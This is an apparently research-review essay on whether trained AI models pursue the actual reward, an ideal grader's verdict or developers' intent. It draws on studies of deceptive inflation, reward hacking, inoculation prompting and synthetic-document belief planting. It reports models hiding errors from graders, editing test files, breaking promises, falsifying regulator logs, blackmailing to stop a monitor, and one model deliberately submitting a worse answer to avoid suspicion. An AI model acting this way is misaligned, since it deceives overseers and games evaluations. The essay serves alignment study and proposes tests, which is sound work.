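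Better graders and later corrections reduce the reward an AI loses by aiming at what an ideal grader would reward. But an AI that aims at the final recorded reward can earn just as much on all the work that people eventually grade correctly, and it earns more on the rest.

### When graders see only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed one source of grading errors mathematically. In their model, people compare pieces of work and tend to prefer the one that seems more valuable, but they see only part of what the AI did and have to guess the rest. Standard training treats these preferences as if people had seen everything, so it rewards work for how good it looks to them.

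The apparent value of the work corresponds to the actual grade, G, and its true value by the same person's standards corresponds to the ideal grade, G\*. The overestimation error is G − G\* when that is positive, and otherwise 0. The underestimation error is G\* − G when that is positive, and otherwise 0. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, both relative to an AI that does as well as possible by G\*:

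- Deceptive inflation: the AI has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average G.
- Overjustification: the AI has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower average G\*.

They prove that if an AI is optimal by G but not by G\*, it must show at least one of these behaviours when compared with an AI that is optimal by G\* but not by G. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the grader.

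In one of their examples, an AI has to install some software and can hide error messages from the log that its grader reads. Here is a version with invented numbers. The installation works half the time. A success is worth 1, a visible failure −0.5 and a hidden failure −0.8. If the log doesn't mention the software, the grader thinks there is a probability *h* that the AI hid a failure and a probability 1 − *h* that it never tried, which is worth 0.

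| Action | Expected G | Expected G\* |
|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Install and hide any errors | 0.5 − 0.4*h* | 0.1 |

Hiding errors earns a higher actual grade whenever *h* is below 0.625. If *h* is 0.1, hiding errors gets 0.46 on average, which is 0.36 too high, a case of deceptive inflation. An AI with the ideal-grader goal would install the software normally and get 0.25.

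Overjustification can happen when the grader is too suspicious. In another of their examples, a successful installation leaves no message, so the grader may assume the AI skipped it. The AI therefore prints a long log that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

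Lang and colleagues show that a grader who can't see everything can still avoid these errors on average, if the grader knows exactly how the AI tends to behave and reasons perfectly. In the example, a grader who knew that the AI always tried to install the software and hid any failure would set *h* to 1, and hiding errors would get only 0.1. But an AI's habits change during training, so a real grader's knowledge of them may often be out of date.

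Later work examines graders' beliefs more closely. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes hidden work from people's failure to predict how an AI's advice will affect them later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose using what human evaluators believe about an AI's behavior to correct its reward. They cite an early experiment in which people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought the hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If developers knew what the viewers believed, they could treat the viewers' approval as approval of holding the ball, and reward that instead. The recorded reward would then be closer to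 the ideal grade.

Lang and colleagues had already tried a simple version with simulated graders whose beliefs they knew exactly. It found the best policy in three of four cases, while the standard method found it in none. This seems more promising than hoping an AI will imagine a better grader for itself, but developers rarely know people's beliefs so precisely. Even if they did, the same feedback could sometimes fit several sets of values.

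### How quickly a small loss adds up

A few grading errors could give a reward-seeking AI an advantage in training over an AI with the ideal-grader goal. Suppose the two AIs behave identically in 98% of training episodes. In the other 2%, the grader makes a mistake that both AIs recognise, and the reward-seeker earns 0.5 more reward by exploiting it. The AI with the ideal-grader goal then earns 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 less reward per episode on average.

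Now imagine that training gives each policy a weight and that every update multiplies this weight by exp(reward). If the ideal-grader policy starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour, its odds after *n* updates are about:

1,000 × exp(−0.01*n*).

The odds are even when *n* is ln(1,000)/0.01, or about 690. After another 690 updates, they are 1,000 to 1 against the ideal-grader policy.

| Episodes with an error the AI can exploit | Updates to lose odds of 1,000 to 1 | Updates to lose odds of 1,000,000 to 1 |
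|---|---|---|
| 2% | 690 | 1,380 |
| 0.2% | 6,900 | 13,800 |
| 0.01% | 138,000 | 276,000 |

Making exploitable errors ten times rarer multiplies the number of updates by ten, while making the starting odds a thousand times better only doubles it. On this model, developers would gain more from removing errors than from giving the AI a stronger initial leaning towards the ideal-grader goal.

### Why gradient descent may behave differently

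Gradient descent adjusts the weights of the single network that produces all of the AI's behaviour. Each update mainly strengthens whatever contributed to the actions in that episode, without comparing the scores of complete policies. If the AI earns a reward for special-casing a test, it may learn to special-case similar tests and otherwise behave as before. It would then have something like the ideal-grader goal with exceptions.

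An AI also has to try an exploit before training can reward it. Suppose 2,000 of its 100,000 training episodes contain an exploitable error, and it tries the exploit in one out of every 10,000 such episodes. The expected number of attempts is 0.2, and the chance of even one attempt is only about 18%. If it tries the exploit in one out of every 100 such episodes, it will make about 20 attempts, not counting any increase caused by reward. Once an attempt is rewarded, training can quickly make such attempts more frequent. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained without safeguards reliably exploited its grader once it had discovered how.

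Harris and colleagues also point out that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so they may not learn a grader's scattered mistakes. They cite a 2023 study in which strong models learned from weaker models' faulty labels and corrected some, but not all, of the mistakes. A consistent bias is harder to avoid, because a network can learn it as a simple rule, such as "agree with the user." Occasional slips by a tired grader may therefore undermine the ideal-grader goal much less than a consistent preference for flattery would.

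Cotra accepts that gradient descent may fail to find the most rewarding behaviour, but doubts that it will fail in exactly the way developers would like. To change her mind, researchers could show that a model recognises red objects, reward it for approaching them, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. They would have to make many such predictions in different areas. The coin experiments don't meet this standard, because going right earned as much reward in training as getting the coin. The ideal-grader goal would have to persist even though it earned less reward.

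Her demand is fair if developers plan to rely on training to favour a goal that loses reward. Failing to meet it would mean that nobody understands training well enough to predict the result, not that the AI must become a reward-seeker.

### Goals that are close to selection

In January 2026, Mallen of Redwood Research gave a more general account of the goals that training favours. An AI's actions affect its reward, the reward affects how training updates its weights, and the updates determine which of its motivations will influence its behaviour once it is in use. Mallen calls an AI a "fitness-seeker" if it wants this influence, or something that comes shortly before it in the chain, such as reward.

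Fitness-seeking goals have two advantages. A single goal applies in every training situation, and pursuing it leads fairly directly to selection. By contrast, a schemer wants influence to achieve something else later, so it has to work out that getting selected will help and check whether another plan would be better. Any part of this reasoning that goes unused in training may gradually disappear.

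Reward on the current episode isn't the only goal of this kind. An AI might care only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones usually counting for less:

*r*<sub>*t*</sub> + *γr*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + *γ*²*r*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …

Basic reinforcement learning strengthens an action in proportion to its return, so the return affects what training selects more directly than the individual rewards do. Another AI might want influence itself and give up reward to get it. Mallen warns that if developers train away reward-seeking whenever they notice it, they may end up with this kind of AI, which is harder to detect. It could behave just like an AI with the ideal-grader goal as long as doing so kept it in use.

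The ideal grade itself is not in the chain:

- conduct → actual grade → recorded reward → weight update → influence
- conduct → ideal grade

The actual and ideal grades depend on the same conduct, so they usually rise and fall together. An AI that pursues the ideal grade will therefore get good rewards most of the time. But only the actual grade directly affects the weight update, so training doesn't reward improvements that only a fully informed grader would notice.

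The developers' intentions aren't in the chain either, and training may favour intent-following even less than the ideal-grader goal. In the billing example, special-casing the tests earned the most reward, followed by the ideal-grader AI's fix with a rewrite and then the intent-following AI's plain fix. Reward will also favour the ideal-grader goal over intent-following on other tasks where the real grader rewards something that the rubric asks for and the developers don't want.

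### What could favour the goal

Before a language model is graded, it is trained on text about expert reviewers, courts of appeal and teachers who correct their marking. It may therefore already have the idea of a better-informed judge, which would make the ideal-grader goal easier to learn. But Cotra notes that pretraining also includes papers about reinforcement learning, so the model could start trying to maximise reward almost immediately. Pretraining also includes text about following people's intentions, and it isn't clear why a model would learn the ideal-grader goal rather than one of these other goals.

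The goal also costs nothing when the AI can't recognise its grader's errors, and trying to exploit errors can backfire. Suppose again that exploiting every error earns a reward-seeker an extra 0.01 per episode on average. It also loses 0.5 whenever it thinks it has found an error in a well-graded episode but is wrong. If this happens in a fraction *x* of the well-graded episodes, exploiting errors pays only if:

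0.98 × *x* × 0.5 < 0.01,

which means that *x* must be below about 2%. An AI that predicts its grader poorly may earn more by simply doing good work. This protection will weaken as the AI gets better at recognising errors.

Early in training, a weak AI cheats clumsily, so its graders catch and punish it. It may develop an aversion to cheating that remains when it could cheat without anyone noticing, much as adults who learned as children not to steal usually don't look for safe opportunities to steal. In the Cold Takes appendices, Cotra objects that early training could just as easily instil some other trait that happened to earn good grades, such as curiosity. She also expects steady rewards for deception to gradually weaken the aversion.

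Her second objection is weaker if the aversion is strong, since an AI that never tries deception never gets rewarded for it. Early habits therefore seem to be the best of these three reasons to expect an AI not to exploit its grader. But an aversion to obvious cheating isn't the same as the ideal-grader goal, because it might not stop the AI from choosing a flattering answer that doesn't feel like cheating.

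### Giving permission for the exploit

Developers can also change what an exploit means by telling a model during training that it may or should do the unwanted thing. This method, called inoculation prompting, removes the instruction when the model goes into use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to imitate coding solutions that worked only on the given test. When they added an instruction asking for such code, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than a model trained without the instruction. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt after training. The wording matters, though. In a test on maths problems, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct made it less sycophantic later, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction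 much less effective.

In reinforcement learning, this kind of permission could remove the ideal-grader goal's disadvantage. Suppose the rubric rewards the AI for doing what the user asks, and the user asks for code that passes the tests by any means. A fully informed grader would give special-casing the tests a high score, so an AI with the ideal-grader goal would do it and lose no reward, as would an intent-following AI. Mallen similarly says that inoculation prompting can help aligned motivations earn close to the maximum reward. But if the rubric still rewards only code quality, the user's instruction doesn't change the ideal grade, so it helps only the intent-following AI.

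In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested inoculation in reinforcement learning. They trained Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in other evaluations, which included chances to frame a colleague for breaking the law and to stop a monitoring system by blackmail. When the training prompt said that cheating counted as aligned behaviour, the models still learned to cheat, but they did about as well on these evaluations as models that had never learned to cheat.

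Permission therefore limited the wider damage in this experiment, although it didn't stop the cheating during training. This result would be expected if the models had kept a goal that allowed cheating only with permission. That goal could be intent-following, the ideal-grader goal or something less general. The benefit may depend on the setup. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable improvement.

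Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny also trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and kept doing so when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models without this preparation. If developers tried to instil the ideal-grader goal in a similar way, the model might describe the goal convincingly and still lose it in later training.

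Other results suggest that inoculation often confines bad behaviour to certain prompts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time under the training prompt and almost never without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, inoculation reduced reward hacking only partially and inconsistently. A model may also behave better after training partly because its prompt has changed, not because it has set aside the unwanted trait, a possible confound described in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026).

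*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already used the method on leading models, in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Africa and Holmes found that users could bring back the bad behaviour by typing the training instruction. They replaced the instruction with an artificial word that users couldn't type. This made the behaviour much harder to trigger in some tasks, but they concluded that the model still had the behaviour.

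More worryingly, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that after inoculation, prompts that merely resembled the training instruction could make models misbehave, even when the prompts meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning.

An AI with the ideal-grader goal should respond to what an instruction means. If the prompt forbids cheating, a fully informed grader would mark cheating down, so the AI should cheat less. Dubiński and colleagues' models seem instead to have linked bad behaviour to the form of the prompt. Their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate examples, so reinforcement learning might have a different effect. But inoculation can make a model look well behaved in ordinary tests without giving it a goal that matches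 what an informed grader would want.

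## What experiments on trained models show

To find out what a model is aiming at, researchers need tests whose results depend on its goal. One approach is to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to models from a real training run at OpenAI.

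### Changing what a model believes

The easiest way to test for this is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues added a note to coding questions saying which style the grader wanted and which style someone else wanted. This revealed some reward-seeking, but the method couldn't reliably show which models had more of it. Sometimes a model recognised the note as a test. In one such case, the model decided to follow the users' preference because it thought the real graders would reward that, which made a reward-seeker look like an intent-following AI.

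They therefore relied on synthetic document finetuning, which changes a model's beliefs through further training:

1. The researchers describe a world in which some claim is true. For example, OpenAI's graders might give higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, than to loops.
2. A language model breaks the description into separate facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
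3. The model under study learns to predict the text of these documents, as it did with ordinary text in pretraining.

The documents describe what the grader wants but never show an AI acting on it. Otherwise, the model could simply copy the AI in the documents.

Teaching a single preference was not enough. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and it learned from the documents that a fictional EU regulation favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions.

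To prevent this, each model learns about two parties that want opposite things, and a second copy of the model learns the reverse. Let *G* be the grader, *D* the other party, *f* a coding style and ¬*f* its opposite. If R is how often a copy uses style *f*, then:

grader gap = R(*G* wants *f*, *D* wants ¬*f*) − R(*G* wants ¬*f*, *D* wants *f*).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if the model sided with the other party, and zero if it always wrote code in the same style.

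Højmark and colleagues often convert each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before subtracting, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 59% multiplies the odds by about 1.4, while a rise from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11.

The experiments compared the grader, users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which a model had little reason to follow. The documents covered comprehensions, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. None of these choices makes code right or wrong, so the model's choice probably reflects either habit or an attempt to match someone's preferences.

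### Checking the method on models with known aims

A large gap would mean little if the method favoured the grader whatever the model's goal was. To check this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and ran the test on each.

On short Python problems, every version favoured the party it had been trained to please. The version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions. On three other sets of coding tasks, the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership again favoured those parties, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

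Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to that model rather than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, so training had to overcome an existing tendency, and it did move the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the method is better at showing whether a model has changed than at showing which party it ultimately favours. The three versions may also have learned their aims more superficially than a model would during a long training run.

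### The trend during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from an o3 run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 models, covering three coding styles, six pairings of the four parties and both directions. They tested the models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. This suggests the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to anyone its documents described.

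The growth was uneven across tasks. On short Python problems, the estimated probability that the gap had grown was at least 99% for every comparison involving the grader. On coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, it was only 17% for the comparison between the grader and users.

The later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, which could explain some of the growth. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers in which the model correctly recalled someone's preference, the average gap still grew. But this left at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on each of ten sets of tasks. When asked directly, all the checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly.

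### Breaking a promise for the grader

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In a task called Broken Promises, a model needs a file-editing tool to complete its work. To get access to the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

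| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so the documents didn't make it more dishonest. It became much more honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, which suggests that honest behaviour in a test could disappear if the model thought the grader wanted something else.

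In a second task, Log Falsification, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. Together, the two tasks make it less likely that the trend applies only to coding style, though both checkpoints come from a single training run.

### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by changing the test files. One was based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, both open-weight models. The two models were a useful independent check because Højmark and colleagues hadn't trained them.

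| Model | Gap before learning to cheat | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are averages over the grader's three opponents, for comprehensions on short Python problems. Redwood Research had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly, which is consistent with the larger increase.

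The documents described preferences about style and didn't mention the cheating that Redwood Research's training had rewarded. The gpt-oss-120b model therefore seems to have learned a fairly general tendency to please graders along with its particular tricks. The evidence is weaker for Kimi K2.5 because its gaps were smaller, and some were reversed on the Broken Promises task, where it almost never used one of the coding styles.

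### How much the grader gap can tell us

The o3 checkpoints hadn't gone through safety training, and that training might have made them care more about what OpenAI's leadership wanted. But the original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had given safety training, also favoured the grader. The o3 checkpoints may also not have taken the leadership's preference seriously, since a strict policy on quotation marks is a rather odd thing for a company's leadership to have. When Højmark and colleagues asked an early and a late checkpoint to rate how realistic the documents were, the late one gave slightly lower ratings for all four parties. They found no sign that documents about the leadership had become much less believable than those about the grader, though they regard this as weak evidence.

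A model that gets better at programming might also think more about graders simply because software and testing are closely related. The gap grew on most of the ten task sets that put coding in an ethically difficult situation, which makes this explanation less likely. A better check would compare the grader with Python's official style guide, but Højmark and colleagues haven't run it.

The method may stop working on more capable models if they realise that somebody has planted their beliefs. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 answers for signs of suspicion and found only one clear case, in which a model wondered whether the information about graders was a "red herring". This is reassuring about these models, but the search would have missed any doubts they didn't express. Developers could also, deliberately or not, train future models to recognise planted facts.

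Even a reliable gap wouldn't show why a model tries to please its grader. Redwood Research's honest tests could help distinguish the possible motives, but the results are hard to interpret when a model reasons at length about what its testers actually want.

### A model trained to exploit its graders' errors

Højmark and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that used synthetic documents in a similar way. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors.

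The model then exploited other errors that it had only read about, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models rated highly, not just a list of tricks. The documents described these ratings as mistakes, which makes this result more relevant to the question about ideal grades than a preference for quotation marks is. A grader who noticed that chocolate had spoiled a recipe would presumably lower the score.

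Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three found it, using methods that included examining the model's internal features, getting it to behave in revealing ways and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it. Developers may therefore be able to discover such a goal even when a model hides it, but they may need much more than the model's answers to do so.

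The experiment shows that a model can learn a general policy of exploiting its graders' errors. The researchers deliberately rewarded this policy, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

### Awareness of a grader is not a motive

Models can also think about graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues summarise evidence from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which report on its models' abilities and behaviour. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a grader might check and adapted their work to it. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

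Claude Fable 5 represented tasks differently depending on how easily it could exploit their grading, and this distinction grew stronger during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

An AI can know about its grader without wanting to please it. The awareness in Anthropic's tests mostly seemed to be a passive belief that somebody would grade the work, although some cases suggested a deliberate attempt to satisfy the grader. When researchers suppressed this awareness, the changes were mainly in habits of style and presentation. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat Anthropic's results as consistent with the trend in their own experiments, but not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

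The loss of reward doesn't establish the AI's motive either. An AI with the ideal-grader goal needs to think about its grader to imagine a better-informed version. If it couldn't, it might no longer know which qualities the rubric rewards. An intent-following AI might also think about the grader to work out what its developers want.

How a model uses its knowledge of a grader is more informative. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An AI that wanted the ideal grade would have no reason to do this, because a fully informed grader would already know about the access. The model may have wanted a good grade from the actual grader, or only to avoid being caught. A single episode is weak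 evidence of what the model usually aims at, but this kind of behaviour would be evidence that a model does not have the ideal-grader goal.

### Why the grader gap can't identify the ideal-grader goal

In Højmark and colleagues' experiments on code style, the grader applies unusual standards but isn't mistaken about anything. If it rewards single quotation marks, a better-informed grader with the same standards would too, so the actual and ideal grades favour the same code.

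An AI with the ideal-grader goal would side with this grader against users and the company's leadership, so it would have a large grader gap and count as a reward-seeker on the test. The growing gap in the o3 run is therefore evidence against intent-following, but we can't tell from it whether the model cared about the grade it would actually get or the one a fully informed grader would give.

The honesty results are slightly harder to interpret. If the rubric rewards finishing the task by any means, even a fully informed grader would approve of the broken promise. But if the rubric rewards honesty and the grader gives high scores only because it doesn't see the promise, a fully informed grader would give a low score. In one example the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership objected to lying, then reasoned that the grader would run the code's tests, and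 broke its promise. That seems more like aiming at the actual grade than the ideal one, but the documents don't establish which it was.

The models that cheated on tests are better evidence about this distinction. If their rubric asked for working code, a fully informed grader would have marked down any solution that passed only because the model had changed the tests. Their training rewarded them for aiming at something other than the ideal grade. This evidence doesn't show which goal a model would learn from a grader that made fewer mistakes.

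### Giving the grader a false belief

A test for the ideal-grader goal has to give the grader a mistake that the AI knows about. Here is one that uses an invented Python library with two functions, *scan* and *fetch*, which do the same job. The rubric rewards the faster one. Two copies of a model learn the following from synthetic documents:

- Copy 1 learns that *fetch* is faster, but that the grader believes *scan* is.
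- Copy 2 learns that *scan* is faster, but that the grader believes *fetch* is.

The documents also explain that the grader reads code without running it, and that nobody will correct its grades later. If R is now how often each copy uses *scan*, then:

belief gap = R(grader believes *scan* is faster, *fetch* is) − R(grader believes *fetch* is faster, *scan* is).

The gap is positive if the model tends to follow the grader's false belief, and negative if it tends to follow the facts, as an AI with the ideal-grader goal would. If the first copy uses *scan* in 25% of its programs and the second in 80%, the gap is −55 points, and the model usually picks the faster function even though this lowers its grade.

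None of the experiments above includes this comparison. Højmark and colleagues set the grader against users, the developer's leadership and a law, but not against a better-informed version of itself. Marks and colleagues taught a model about graders' errors but then trained it to exploit those errors.

A negative belief gap wouldn't distinguish an AI with the ideal-grader goal from one that follows the developers' intent. The developers presumably want the faster function too, so both AIs would make the same choices. To tell them apart, researchers need another comparison in which a fully informed grader uses a rubric that rewards something the developers don't want.

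In this comparison, both copies know that *scan* is faster and that *fetch* uses less memory. One copy learns that the rubric rewards speed while the developers care more about memory. The other copy learns the reverse. Then:

rubric gap = R(rubric rewards speed, developers want low memory) − R(rubric rewards low memory, developers want speed).

This resembles Højmark and colleagues' comparison between the grader and OpenAI's leadership. However, the documents would have to make clear that the grader is fully informed and that knowing what the developers want wouldn't change how it applies the rubric. The two gaps together can separate four possible aims:

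| What the model aims at | Belief gap | Rubric gap |
|---|---|---|
| The actual grade | Positive | Positive |
| The ideal grade | Negative | Positive |
| What the developers intended | Negative | Negative |
| Fast code for its own sake | Negative | Zero |

If the AI imagines a grader who may revise the rubric to suit the developers, it will give the same results as an intent-following AI. The test therefore detects the ideal-grader goal only when the imagined grader keeps the rubric fixed.

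### What could spoil the test

After reading thousands of documents about a grader that falsely believes *scan* is faster, the model might come to believe it too. It would then use *scan* for that reason, but the researchers would take this as evidence that it was exploiting the grader. They could ask the model which function is faster and discard the result if it didn't know.

Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that this problem could be serious. One of their models had learned to please OpenAI's leadership, and then learned that the leadership and EU law favoured opposite things. It recalled the leadership's preference almost every time but the law's only 27% of the time. When they trained it on only the documents about the law, it recalled the law's preference every time. An AI that strongly favours its grader might have similar trouble remembering that the grader is wrong.

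A reward-seeker that expects someone to correct its grade later could also look like an AI with the ideal-grader goal, so researchers should ask the model what it expects to happen to its grade.

Researchers should also try the test on models whose aims they know. A model like the one Marks and colleagues trained should have a positive belief gap. For comparison, researchers could train another model on the same documents about graders' errors but reward it for resisting some of those errors. If that model also resisted errors it had only read about, and still followed the rubric when the developers wanted something else, it would be a useful example of the ideal-grader goal.

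With those checks in place, researchers could measure both gaps at several checkpoints during ordinary training to test whether training erodes the ideal-grader goal, and how quickly. If a model starts out aiming at the ideal grade and then learns to exploit its grader, its belief gap should change from negative to positive while its rubric gap stays positive.

The method can use only facts that the researchers know, because they have to put those facts in the documents. A model could therefore choose the faster function every time, yet still imagine a poorly informed grader when it knows something that no person does.
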